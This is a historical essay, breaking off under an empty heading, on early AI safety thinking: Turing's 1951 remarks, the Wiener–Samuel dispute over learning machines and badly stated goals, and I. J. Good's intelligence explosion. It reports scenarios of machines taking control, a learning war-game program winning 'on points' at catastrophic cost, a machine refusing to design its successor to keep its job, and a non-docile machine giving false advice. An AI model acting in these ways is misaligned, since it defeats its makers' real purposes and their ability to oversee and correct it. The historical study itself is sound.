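# Early AI safety research before the field had funding, conferences or laboratories

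## What the early researchers lacked, and what evidence survives

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One part of it studies how people could stay in control of machines more capable than they are. Companies, universities and several governments now pay staff to study this problem. Between the 1950s and about 2015, the few mathematicians, philosophers, programmers and computer scientists who worked on it did so alongside other jobs or on private donations, and published wherever editors would accept their work.

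The early researchers lacked funding, venues and laboratories dedicated to AI safety, though several held good university posts. Dedicated funding means money that a donor or agency gives explicitly for research on the control of advanced AI. It does not include the salary of a statistics professor who writes about superhuman machines at weekends. A venue means a conference, workshop or journal that invites papers on the subject and has referees who expect to read them. A laboratory means a standing group in a university, company or charity, with posts for the work.

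### Turing's remarks of 1951

The worry that machines might take control is nearly as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing argued that engineers could start with a fairly simple machine and have a schoolmaster educate it, much like a child. If this worked, he thought, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die and could converse with one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. In another broadcast that year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", Turing mentioned that machines could be kept subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he did not develop the idea.

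These seem to be the earliest remarks by a founder of computing on machines taking over. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, John von Neumann made a related observation in 1948, that automata above a certain level could construct "higher entities", but he did not discuss who would control them.

It is unclear how seriously Turing meant the passage about machines taking control. His radio talks survive only as transcripts, as IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* notes, so his tone of voice is lost. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in 2004, dismissed the passage as comic-strip stuff. Readers who come to it after the recent progress in AI are more inclined to see foresight in it.

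### The basic terms

Turing gave the schoolmaster two keys for telling the machine how well it had done, one for pleasure and one for pain. This is an early description of a *reward signal*, the number that a learning agent receives after each step and is designed to maximise. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might get one point whenever its sensor registers a clean patch of floor. Over time it learns to do whatever earns points, which its owner hopes will be cleaning.

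An *agent* is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. The vacuum cleaner is an agent, and so is a program that monitors air fares and buys a ticket when the price drops.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as large as it can in expectation. To find the expected utility of an action *a*, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

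EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a courier robot assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 6 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. The main road is certain to make the parcel late, so it is worth 6. A short cut gives a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of losing the parcel, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot takes the short cut, even if it runs through somebody's flower bed, because its designers assigned no value to flower beds. Much of the early work on control deals with such omissions. The robot's numbers form a utility function, which ranks states of the world. A reward signal differs in that it arrives through a physical channel, such as a sensor, which can go wrong.

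*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, describes how researchers in the 2000s began to reason about AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, which made a speculative subject more rigorous. This model is an idealisation. The paper notes that humans do not obviously maximise anything, and that it remains unclear whether generally intelligent machines would.

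*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but cannot draft a letter or keep accounts is not AGI. The statistician I. J. Good called a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual work an *ultraintelligent machine*, and thought it would design still better ones in an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a machine a *superintelligence*.

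An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A dam burst that drowns a city is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because people elsewhere survive and rebuild. A disease that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would rule by machines that people could never again overrule, even if everyone survived.

### Money for AI research itself

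AI research itself had sponsors from the beginning. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, and later money came mostly from the American armed forces. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, gives the details. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began work on their theorem-proving program while employed by the RAND Corporation, which existed to support the US Air Force. The Navy funded the university laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt developed perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. In the 1960s the largest sponsor was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than all other funders worldwide combined. ARPA gave most of this money to MIT and Stanford, and it held no formal competition for the funds and did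 not ask for specific results.

These sums were small compared with the cost of air-defence computers, but they paid for laboratories, and a profession grew up around them. By mid-1978 the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, had 3,500 members. In 1979 AI researchers founded their own society, the AAAI, which is still the main one in the United States.

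A sponsor this indulgent makes lack of money a weaker explanation for why nobody in AI studied control. Haigh, in his Communications of the ACM column, describes the founders as diverting a little Cold War money to their own obsessions, and control could presumably have been one of these. Some founders also thought capable machines were not far off. Simon declared in 1960 that within much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. In the passage that Haigh quotes, Simon goes on to predict which jobs would be left, expecting more elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers and fewer scientists and executives, but he does not mention control of the machines. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, which must have made speculative grants harder to get but cannot explain the neglect of control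 in the 1960s.

### When each kind of support first existed

For the control of advanced machines, the equivalent dates come some forty to sixty years later.

| Year | What first existed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | An organisation: the Singularity Institute | It meant to build advanced AI as well as make it safe |
| 2005 | A university institute: the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | AI was one of several subjects |
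| 2008 | A regular conference series on AGI | Most participants came to discuss how to build AGI |
| 2015 | An open grant round: the Future of Life Institute | "First of its kind" is the organiser's own description |
| 2016 | A university centre for AI safety led by computer scientists, at Berkeley | Oxford and Cambridge won money for a joint policy centre in 2015 |
| 2016 | A workshop at a major machine-learning conference | A general AI conference and a symposium came earlier |

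Timelines Wiki dates the founding of the Singularity Institute, the non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to 27 July 2000. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with the declared purpose of creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name for powerful AI whose goals reliably benefit people.

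Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford started small. The *FHI Final Report* gives the institute's first term as three years, and according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the seed grant was enough for a few people over that period. The grant was a small part of a gift to Oxford of more than £70 million.

The 2008 conference gave papers on AGI a regular venue, which could also include papers on its dangers. Researchers in machine ethics, the related study of how machines should make moral choices, had already held an AAAI symposium in 2005. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that 37 teams won grants in 2015, out of nearly 300 applicants.

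Whether the two entries for 2016 are correct depends on their wording. Oxford had housed Bostrom's group for eleven years when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* also reports that the largest award of the 2015 grant round went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre. Berkeley's centre was therefore the first only in the sense that it was both devoted to AI safety and based among computer scientists.

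The workshop took place on 23 June 2016 in New York, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and two of its six organisers came from MIRI. The call for papers, Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), does not claim that the workshop was the first of its kind. It presents the subject mainly as reliability: how a system that worked in the past can keep working when its inputs change. Eighteen months earlier, AAAI, a general AI conference, had hosted a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, which one speaker describes in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*. That workshop had accepted a paper on control, about agents that would let people shut them down, as MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced. In December 2015, NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had hosted a symposium of talks and panels, including panels on the arrival of general AI and on research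 priorities. A workshop with a call for papers also gave researchers somewhere to publish. A second workshop under the same title, at NIPS in December 2016, featured 29 papers on AI safety, according to its co-sponsor CSER, the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk.

### Documents of the time and later recollection

It is harder to establish what colleagues thought of all this. Some of the evidence dates from the time, such as letters, reviews, programmes and reports written within days of a meeting. The rest is what participants recalled in interviews, memoirs and institutional histories.

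The 2015 NIPS symposium shows why it matters when an account was written. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, was well known for comparing worry about general AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and on the panel he changed Mars to Alpha Centauri. Krakovna (2015) reported in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, published that same month, that Ng also endorsed long-term safety research, saying it was not his cup of tea but someone should be doing it. Anyone retelling the episode ten years later could easily leave out the endorsement. Krakovna was not a neutral witness, however. She helped organise the symposium with others from the Future of Life Institute, which promotes such research, so her account needs to be read with her interests in mind.

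Another problem with recollection is that memories fade and turn into stories. Anders Sandberg worked at the Oxford institute and wrote its final report. In the abstract, which Pablo (2024) reproduces in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, he calls the report an oral history and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Asterisk repeats a story about how the institute got its first money, involving Bostrom's seat at a donors' dinner, but labels it "lore" because the details have become hazy after twenty years.

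Sometimes an early document and a later account of the same fact differ. MIRI now calls for a stop to AI development and describes itself as the first organisation to work on alignment, or giving AI the goals its makers intend, as a technical problem. Yudkowsky's early notice for the Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the institute's long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans. The notice lists Friendly AI among the subjects under study, so MIRI's claim to have been first may well be true, but MIRI's description omits that the founders originally set out to build the kind of AI they now want stopped. Burden et al. could not establish exactly when the institute changed course.

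Selection also distorts the surviving evidence. Journalists interview the people whose ideas later won money and followers, and those people's old papers are the ones that get read. Haigh describes the same effect in mainstream AI. Researchers at a few elite laboratories remembered the years after 1973 as a "winter" of lost funding, and their account became the common one because they gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Yet membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, according to figures in Communications of the ACM.

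Early AI safety research had no organisations to join, so membership counts cannot correct its history. Only traces survive of other people who wrote on the subject and had no following. Timelines Wiki lists Cecil Maxwell, who argued in 1966 that nations would have to hand decisions to machines or be dominated by nations that had, and Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 on how hard it would be to predict anything after superintelligence. It also lists a 1996 book by Blay Whitby and a 2004 book by the legal scholar Richard Posner. For both books it cites a list of earlier work that MIRI drew up in 2013, so even some of the forgotten authors are known through a prominent organisation.

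Missing reactions are the hardest evidence to interpret. If no review of a paper survives, its author's colleagues may have despised it or never seen it. When someone laughed at the idea in conversation, the only surviving account usually comes from the person who was laughed at.

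## Norbert Wiener's warning and Arthur Samuel's reply, 1960

*Science* published Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* on 6 May 1960 and Arthur Samuel's reply, which Samuel called a refutation, on 16 September. Few people were better placed to judge Wiener's case than Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written the checkers program on which much of it rested.

Wiener had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1919, according to *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 *U.S. News & World Report* interview with him. He was known for *Cybernetics*, his 1948 book on control and communication in living things and machines. The *Science* article grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959 to an American Association for the Advancement of Science committee concerned with human welfare. Research on controlling machines had no meeting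 or journal of its own, but Wiener was prominent enough to reach an audience without one.

### Wiener's case from checkers

Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He attributed to the man in the street the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who could step in at any time and change its policy, an attitude Wiener rejected entirely.

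His evidence came from programs that play games. In the simplest kind, as he described it, the program rates each possible move on several features, such as the pieces it wins or loses and how freely the remaining pieces can move. It multiplies each feature *f* by a fixed weight *w*, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Suppose a captured piece has a weight of 3 and each square of free movement a weight of 1. A move that captures one piece but gives up two squares scores 3 − 2 = 1. A move that changes neither scores 0, so the program captures the piece. An opponent who notices this can set the same trap in every game.

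A learning program periodically reviews past games and works out which weights are most closely associated with winning. If it raises the weight for free movement to 2, the same capture scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the program does not take the piece. The old trap no longer works, although no programmer chose the new weight.

Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, a program like Samuel's could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. He concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. This goes too far if control means the power to stop the machine, since Samuel could switch off the computer between any two moves. It is right in a narrower sense, because Samuel could not predict the program's moves or explain them as quickly as the program made them.

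Wiener noted that checkers programs were clumsy in the endgame because they applied one strategy throughout, and a nearly empty board calls for a different one. He was more generous about chess programs, which he thought already played a fair amateur game. Four years later, Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for Fortune, that no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. Seymour Papert of MIT used the heading "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates" for a section of *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, his reply to a philosopher who had criticised AI. The section is next to two on Herbert Simon's predictions, so Papert was presumably objecting to claims about what programs could do, not to Wiener's warning.

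### Why criticism may come too late

Wiener granted that people may in principle eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried about the delay. Machines work far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, and a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. Criticism of the machine may then be correct but come too late to prevent harm. He compared this to a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall. He thought that preventing disasters would require human understanding of machines to advance in step with their performance.

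This argument applies to any process that is fast, hard to follow and hard to reverse, whether or not the machines involved are cleverer than people. Wiener said that machines often outdo people at a task without exceeding their intelligence in any way.

Wiener's warning also applies to Turing's 1951 suggestion that people could keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, because someone has to know when such a moment has come. Wiener compared the difficulty to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this disease may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because the brain receives no signals about the position of the limbs. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but lack the timely information needed to know when to use it.

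Wiener thought learning made the information harder to get, because the designer loses sight of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He distinguished machines with a rigid policy from machines whose policy improves with experience, and saw no definite limit to how many further levels engineers might add. But he thought that, for a long time at least, there would be some level at which the brain was better.

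### Winning by the wrong rules

The most original part of the article concerns goals. Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for victory in the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that "would win a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything people cared about, including national survival.

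For example, suppose the game gives 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and takes away 10 for each base lost, but its designers forget to count cities. An attack that destroys eight enemy bases and loses five of one's own scores 80 − 50 = 30, even if every city on both sides is destroyed. A truce scores 0, so a program that learns to play this game well will learn to attack. Its calculations are correct, and a faster or better program would only find the attack sooner.

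Wiener's civilian example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many bottles that the unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The problem is that the owner asked for bottles when he wanted profit, not that the machine ran too fast for anyone to follow.

Wiener found the same pattern in stories about magic, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man receives a talisman that grants three wishes and asks for £200. An official from his son's factory then tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his third wish to send it away.

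Wiener drew a general rule from these cases. If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave no mathematics for this rule, and formal models of misdirected goals did not appear until around 2008 to 2012.

According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects past fears about technology and mostly doubts them, Wiener had already raised this concern in 1949, in the second of two drafts of an article for The New York Times. He warned that machines would do what people asked of them, which might differ from what people ought to ask. The editor wanted to combine the drafts, but Wiener declined, and the newspaper did not print the article.

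One passage in the Science article depends on a different idea. Wiener compared machines to slaves, whom a master wants to be both intelligent and obedient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and that the rule of machines Samuel Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines improved. A slave, however, has wishes of his own before anyone gives him orders. The war game and bottle factory examples involve no such wishes, and Wiener's readers could easily miss the difference.

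### Samuel's reply

Samuel was a serious opponent. He had worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and taught at the University of Illinois before joining IBM in 1949, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*. His paper on machine learning and checkers appeared in July 1959, according to History of Information's *Arthur Samuel Proves that Machines Can Learn from Past Errors*, five months before Wiener's lecture. *Arthur Samuel*, an obituary in AI Magazine, says that nobody did better work on making computers learn from experience between 1949 and the late 1960s.

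Samuel defended the belief that Wiener had rejected. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the passage. Pessimists Archive gives the same sentence with the added words "Wiener to the contrary".

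Samuel argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. When his checkers program gives up a piece to win two, for example, a spectator may say that it intends a trap. Samuel would answer that the trap followed from the aim of winning, which he had set, and the rule for judging positions, which he had written. The same explanation applies to the program's weights, which nobody chose, because he had written the rule for changing them.

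Samuel also fully expected programs that changed their own rules, and even programs that showed one machine how to design a more powerful one, Burck reported in 1964. But somebody would first have to show a machine how to do these things, and to do that people would need to understand them even better themselves, so they would necessarily remain in control. If a machine seemed to go beyond its instructions, he argued, higher-level instructions must account for its behaviour, and a person wrote the first of them.

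Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He evidently took both to be absurd. Some of the best-known AI researchers were willing to accept the second. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that a person is just as determinate as a computer, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterward. They saw the absence of a separate will as no reason why a machine could not do practically everything a brain can do.

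The statement that nothing comes out that has not gone in can also be read in two ways. One reading is that the output follows from the program and the data, which is true of any working computer. The other is that the programmer foresaw the output, which is false of Samuel's own checkers program. According to Burck, a game of checkers offers about 10⁴⁰ choices, far too many for any person or machine to go through. The program's moves followed from its instructions and data, but they still surprised Samuel. He needed only the first reading to show that machines have no will, but he needed something closer to the second to reassure people that they would remain in control.

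Samuel's explanation of why the program beat him supports Wiener's point about speed. He told Burck that the program used nothing unknown to man, but that its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. A person who needs years to check the analysis cannot correct it while the program is doing it.

Samuel allowed one apparent exception. People might one day build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters by strengthening its own connections, was a small step in that direction. Samuel thought too little was known about the brain's wiring to make a reasonable copy, and he put the chance of doing so at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

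Burck also cited an estimate that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The total seems to be a mistake, because at those prices his own figures of 10 billion cells and about 100 connections each come to roughly $10 billion, less than the Apollo programme cost. Samuel had a better argument in 1964, which was that nobody knew how the brain was wired. That argument is much weaker now, because engineers build most advanced AI from artificial neural networks without copying the brain or understanding in detail what the trained network does.

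### Does the reply cover badly stated goals?

Samuel's argument does not answer Wiener's warning. Suppose he is right that the machinery in the bottle factory has no will, and that its apparent intention to fill the warehouse is a subsidiary one, derived by the programmer's rules from the instruction to make as many bottles as possible. The owner still goes bankrupt, even though everything the machinery did followed from what people put into it. In the war game, the machine likewise carries out an intention "as specified in advance", but the specification leaves out the survival of the cities.

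Samuel's account of machines is therefore nearly a premise of Wiener's argument. If a machine only follows instructions, mistakes in them matter a great deal, because it lacks the good sense that might let it notice that the owner did not really want a mountain of bottles.

Samuel could have replied that the fault then lies with people, and Wiener would have agreed. In the 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that if people turned out to be less clever than their machines, the result would be suicide, not murder. The two men differed over whether human fault was reassuring. Knowing that people are to blame is some comfort to a computer company, but it does little for people living under a badly programmed weapons system.

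A better objection to Wiener is that people notice bad results and correct them. Burck made this objection in his Fortune article, but he was answering a different warning in Science, by David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur L. Kobler. They feared that people would give machines problems that nobody had properly defined. For example, a computer might plot a highway's route from physical factors alone and overlook the ugliness it would cause. They also worried that military systems would react too quickly for the officers nominally in charge. Burck answered that a company that left its decisions to a machine would soon lose to smarter competitors, and that experts were already studying the problem of speed. But he admitted that only fools would ignore the warning.

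This is a fair answer for bottle factories, because owners can count their stock, and those who do not will go out of business. It works less well for nuclear war, where there might be no chance to learn from the first serious mistake. Wiener made this point in the interview when he said that there were no experts in atomic war because nobody had any experience of one.

Wiener also suggested a safer use of computers. He said people needed systems that worked out what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances and told them when not to push it, rather than a machine that told them when to push it. He said that magic, like the automaton, might give people what they asked for, but "it won't tell you what to ask for".

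### Samuel's judgement in 1981

Samuel left IBM for Stanford in 1966 and kept his opinion of Wiener's warning. P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh who was editing Wiener's papers, asked Samuel to comment on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", which Wiener had published in the early 1950s. In a covering letter of 4 March, Samuel (1981) told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. He said he had revised his comments and hoped they were now acceptable.

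Several versions of the comments survive among Samuel's computer files. In a draft from the day before the letter, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) calls the earlier paper level-headed and contrasts it with the Science article of 1960. In later years, Samuel wrote, Wiener developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified and that computers had done a great deal of good.

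The phrase about paranoia recurs in only some of the other versions. In one that omits it, Samuel wrote that people who followed Wiener's view were doing science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". This is probably the closest he came to answering the point about badly stated goals, and it is again about blame. The versions also differ on how Wiener would have reacted to later progress. In one, Samuel wrote that Wiener would have seen that his fears were unjustified, while in another he feared that recent advances in microchips would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession.

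Samuel wrote these working drafts at 79, when he was struggling to be polite about a dead colleague. They are good evidence of what he thought, but they do not show which wording, if any, Masani printed. Samuel's letter suggests that earlier comments had already needed changing. The remark about paranoia is therefore not safe to quote as his published verdict.

The drafts also preserve a line from Wiener's earlier paper that makes the 1960 dispute look rather odd. Wiener had written that the machine's dangers were not those of an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel commented in one version that this conclusion was still valid, so the two men had agreed on the point that Samuel pressed hardest in his refutation. Samuel had some excuse for missing this in Wiener's comparison with slaves, but not in the war game.

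### Heard, but not followed

Wiener's warning made headlines, and reporters called him a new and better-educated Samuel Butler, according to Pessimists Archive. He lectured on these ideas at Yale in January 1962 and led a seminar at Royaumont, near Paris, that summer. He then rewrote the material as a book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, with a preface dated August 1963. By February 1964, when U.S. News & World Report interviewed him, he had received the National Medal of Science at the White House. He died in March 1964.

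Hardly anyone in computing took up the problem as research, perhaps partly because Wiener gave other people little to work on. He ended the Science article by asking scientists to use their full imagination to examine where new powers might lead. This was sensible advice, but a student could not turn it into a thesis. He proposed no test for whether a purpose was well stated, and no program that would ask its owner before doing something drastic. He also had no group or grants for the subject, and his salary came from teaching mathematics.

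Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation discussed the mood among researchers in *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, which a bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011) dates to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply. The trade magazine Datamation ran a version in March 1963. Armer defended research on machine intelligence against people who dismissed or disliked the idea. He thought their hostility was holding the research back and wanted them to tolerate the work, though he did not expect to convert them. His survey is therefore also advocacy, and RAND employed AI researchers.

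Burck found similar nervousness in 1964, when many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain. Researchers who felt under this kind of suspicion may have seen Wiener, a famous mathematician who talked about machines dominating mankind, as another source of trouble. Some computer specialists complained that even Johnson and Kobler, whose warning was much milder, must think computer owners vastly stupid or bent on self-destruction.

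In 1962 Samuel's checkers program won a single game against Robert Nealey in a publicised match. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the story grew until people wrongly believed that computers had solved checkers. Samuel had reason to think that the public overestimated his machine, and he could sincerely see his reply to Wiener as correcting the same error.

Others thought the question was pointless because nobody could stop the technology. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that trying to halt it was like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that people could only build dams to control the flow. Wiener partly agreed, since people could not unlearn how to build computers. But he said they did not have to use a new machine, or a new weapon, as soon as it existed.

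### Joseph Weizenbaum and the lone heretic

Joseph Weizenbaum, also of MIT, was the best-known critic inside AI in the next decade. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he attacked colleagues whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia". He feared that people would let machines make moral and social judgements the machines did not understand, whereas Wiener worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal too well.

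Weizenbaum became a pariah among his scientific colleagues, according to *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966*, a Los Angeles Times column about a new history of ELIZA. Some of the reasons it gives have little to do with the merits of his argument. He opposed the Vietnam War and campaigned against military research at universities, while many of his colleagues depended on Pentagon money. It is hard to tell how much of their anger was about AI, how much was about the war, and how much was about the insult in his book.

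Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, questions the familiar picture of a lone dissenter facing a united profession. She does not deny that other researchers attacked the dissenter's book, but argues that some of them had discussed the dangers themselves. In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to consider the social effects of machine intelligence. Donald Michie of Edinburgh organised the meeting, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. Their list of risks included a "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", which is close to what Wiener had written twelve years earlier. Michie also asked them in a questionnaire whether the risk of an ultimate "take-over" was significant.

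Yet the reading Michie chose for the meeting included a paper by Weizenbaum but not Wiener's article. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told the group it was too early to speculate, and the conclusion they all signed committed nobody to further work. Powell considers McCarthy's argument disingenuous, given how freely the participants made predictions, and thinks fear for their funding was one motive. She also corrects an earlier history by Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy refused to attend.

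## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1962 to 1970

According to the British statistician I. J. Good, Samuel's assurance that nothing comes out of a computer that people have not put in was already a cliché at computing meetings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good wrote that the cliché had helped beginners understand early computers but was becoming less convincing, because programs could now play checkers and prove simple theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. In a note, he proposed saying that a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

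Good asked what would happen if people had a very capable machine design machines, whereas Wiener had earlier asked about the consequences of giving a machine the wrong purpose.

### The argument step by step

Good set out his answer most fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in 1965 in the series *Advances in Computers*. The argument takes up one paragraph:

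1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

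The third step is fairly strong. People designed the first machine, so a better designer than its makers ought to be able to improve on their work. But Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, whereas a large team would presumably build it. A machine that outdoes every individual engineer might still be a worse designer than a thousand of them working together. Speed would help close this gap, since Good expected electronic parts to work about a million times as fast as neurons.

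Good also considered a machine that refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, an idea he had found in a science fiction story. He suggested that its owners could instead let it improve itself by adding new equipment until nobody would recognise it.

The fourth step is weaker, because one improvement does not guarantee a larger one afterwards. Suppose a machine's design ability starts at 100 on some agreed scale, and its first redesign adds 10 points. Each later round then adds *r* times as much as the round before:

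ability after *n* rounds = 100 + 10 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹)

| Rounds completed | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 125 | 120 | 115 |
| 5 | 232 | 150 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 1,233 | 200 | just under 120 |

The gains grow without limit when *r* is above 1 but shrink when it is below 1, in which case their total stays below 10/(1 − *r*). That limit is 20 points for *r* = 0.5 and 100 points for *r* = 0.9, so at 0.9 the machine nearly doubles its ability before progress fades. That could be enough for it to surpass people without an explosion.

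The length of each round also matters. If every round adds only 10 points, but the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will fit into two years, until they reach some physical limit.

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises do not show that *r* is above 1. A better designer gets more out of each attempt, but the easiest improvements are used up first. Only experience with real machines could show which effect is stronger.

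Others had seen that there might be a threshold. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline he posted under the name lukeprog, quotes lectures that von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann said that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, but that above it the process can "become explosive", with each machine building a more complex one.

In his 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that none existed. If there was one, he saw specially bred men and women as the main hope for explosive progress. An editor added in a bracketed note that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The objection is sound, although the editor's example, psychical research, now seems a poor one.

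### Asking the machine how to control it

Good did not develop his condition that the machine be docile. On his account, people need not know how to control an ultraintelligent machine before they build one, because a docile machine could tell them how. But a machine that was not docile could give false advice, and people far less clever than it might not notice. To trust the advice, they would already have to know that the machine was honest, which is much of the problem they wanted it to solve.

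Good's plan makes more sense as a way to keep control of machines than as a way to gain it. A docile first machine could help people make the second one docile, before machines became too complicated for anyone to check. But someone would still have to make the first one docile, and Good did not explain how.

Good nevertheless wanted the machine built soon. The paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", and doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it. On these figures the cost is a billionth of the machine's value, so even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the expected value would equal the cost.

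Good admitted, however, that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. This uncertainty undermines the calculation. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the project is worth starting only if the benefit is more likely, and the modest budget hardly matters.

### What fills most of the paper

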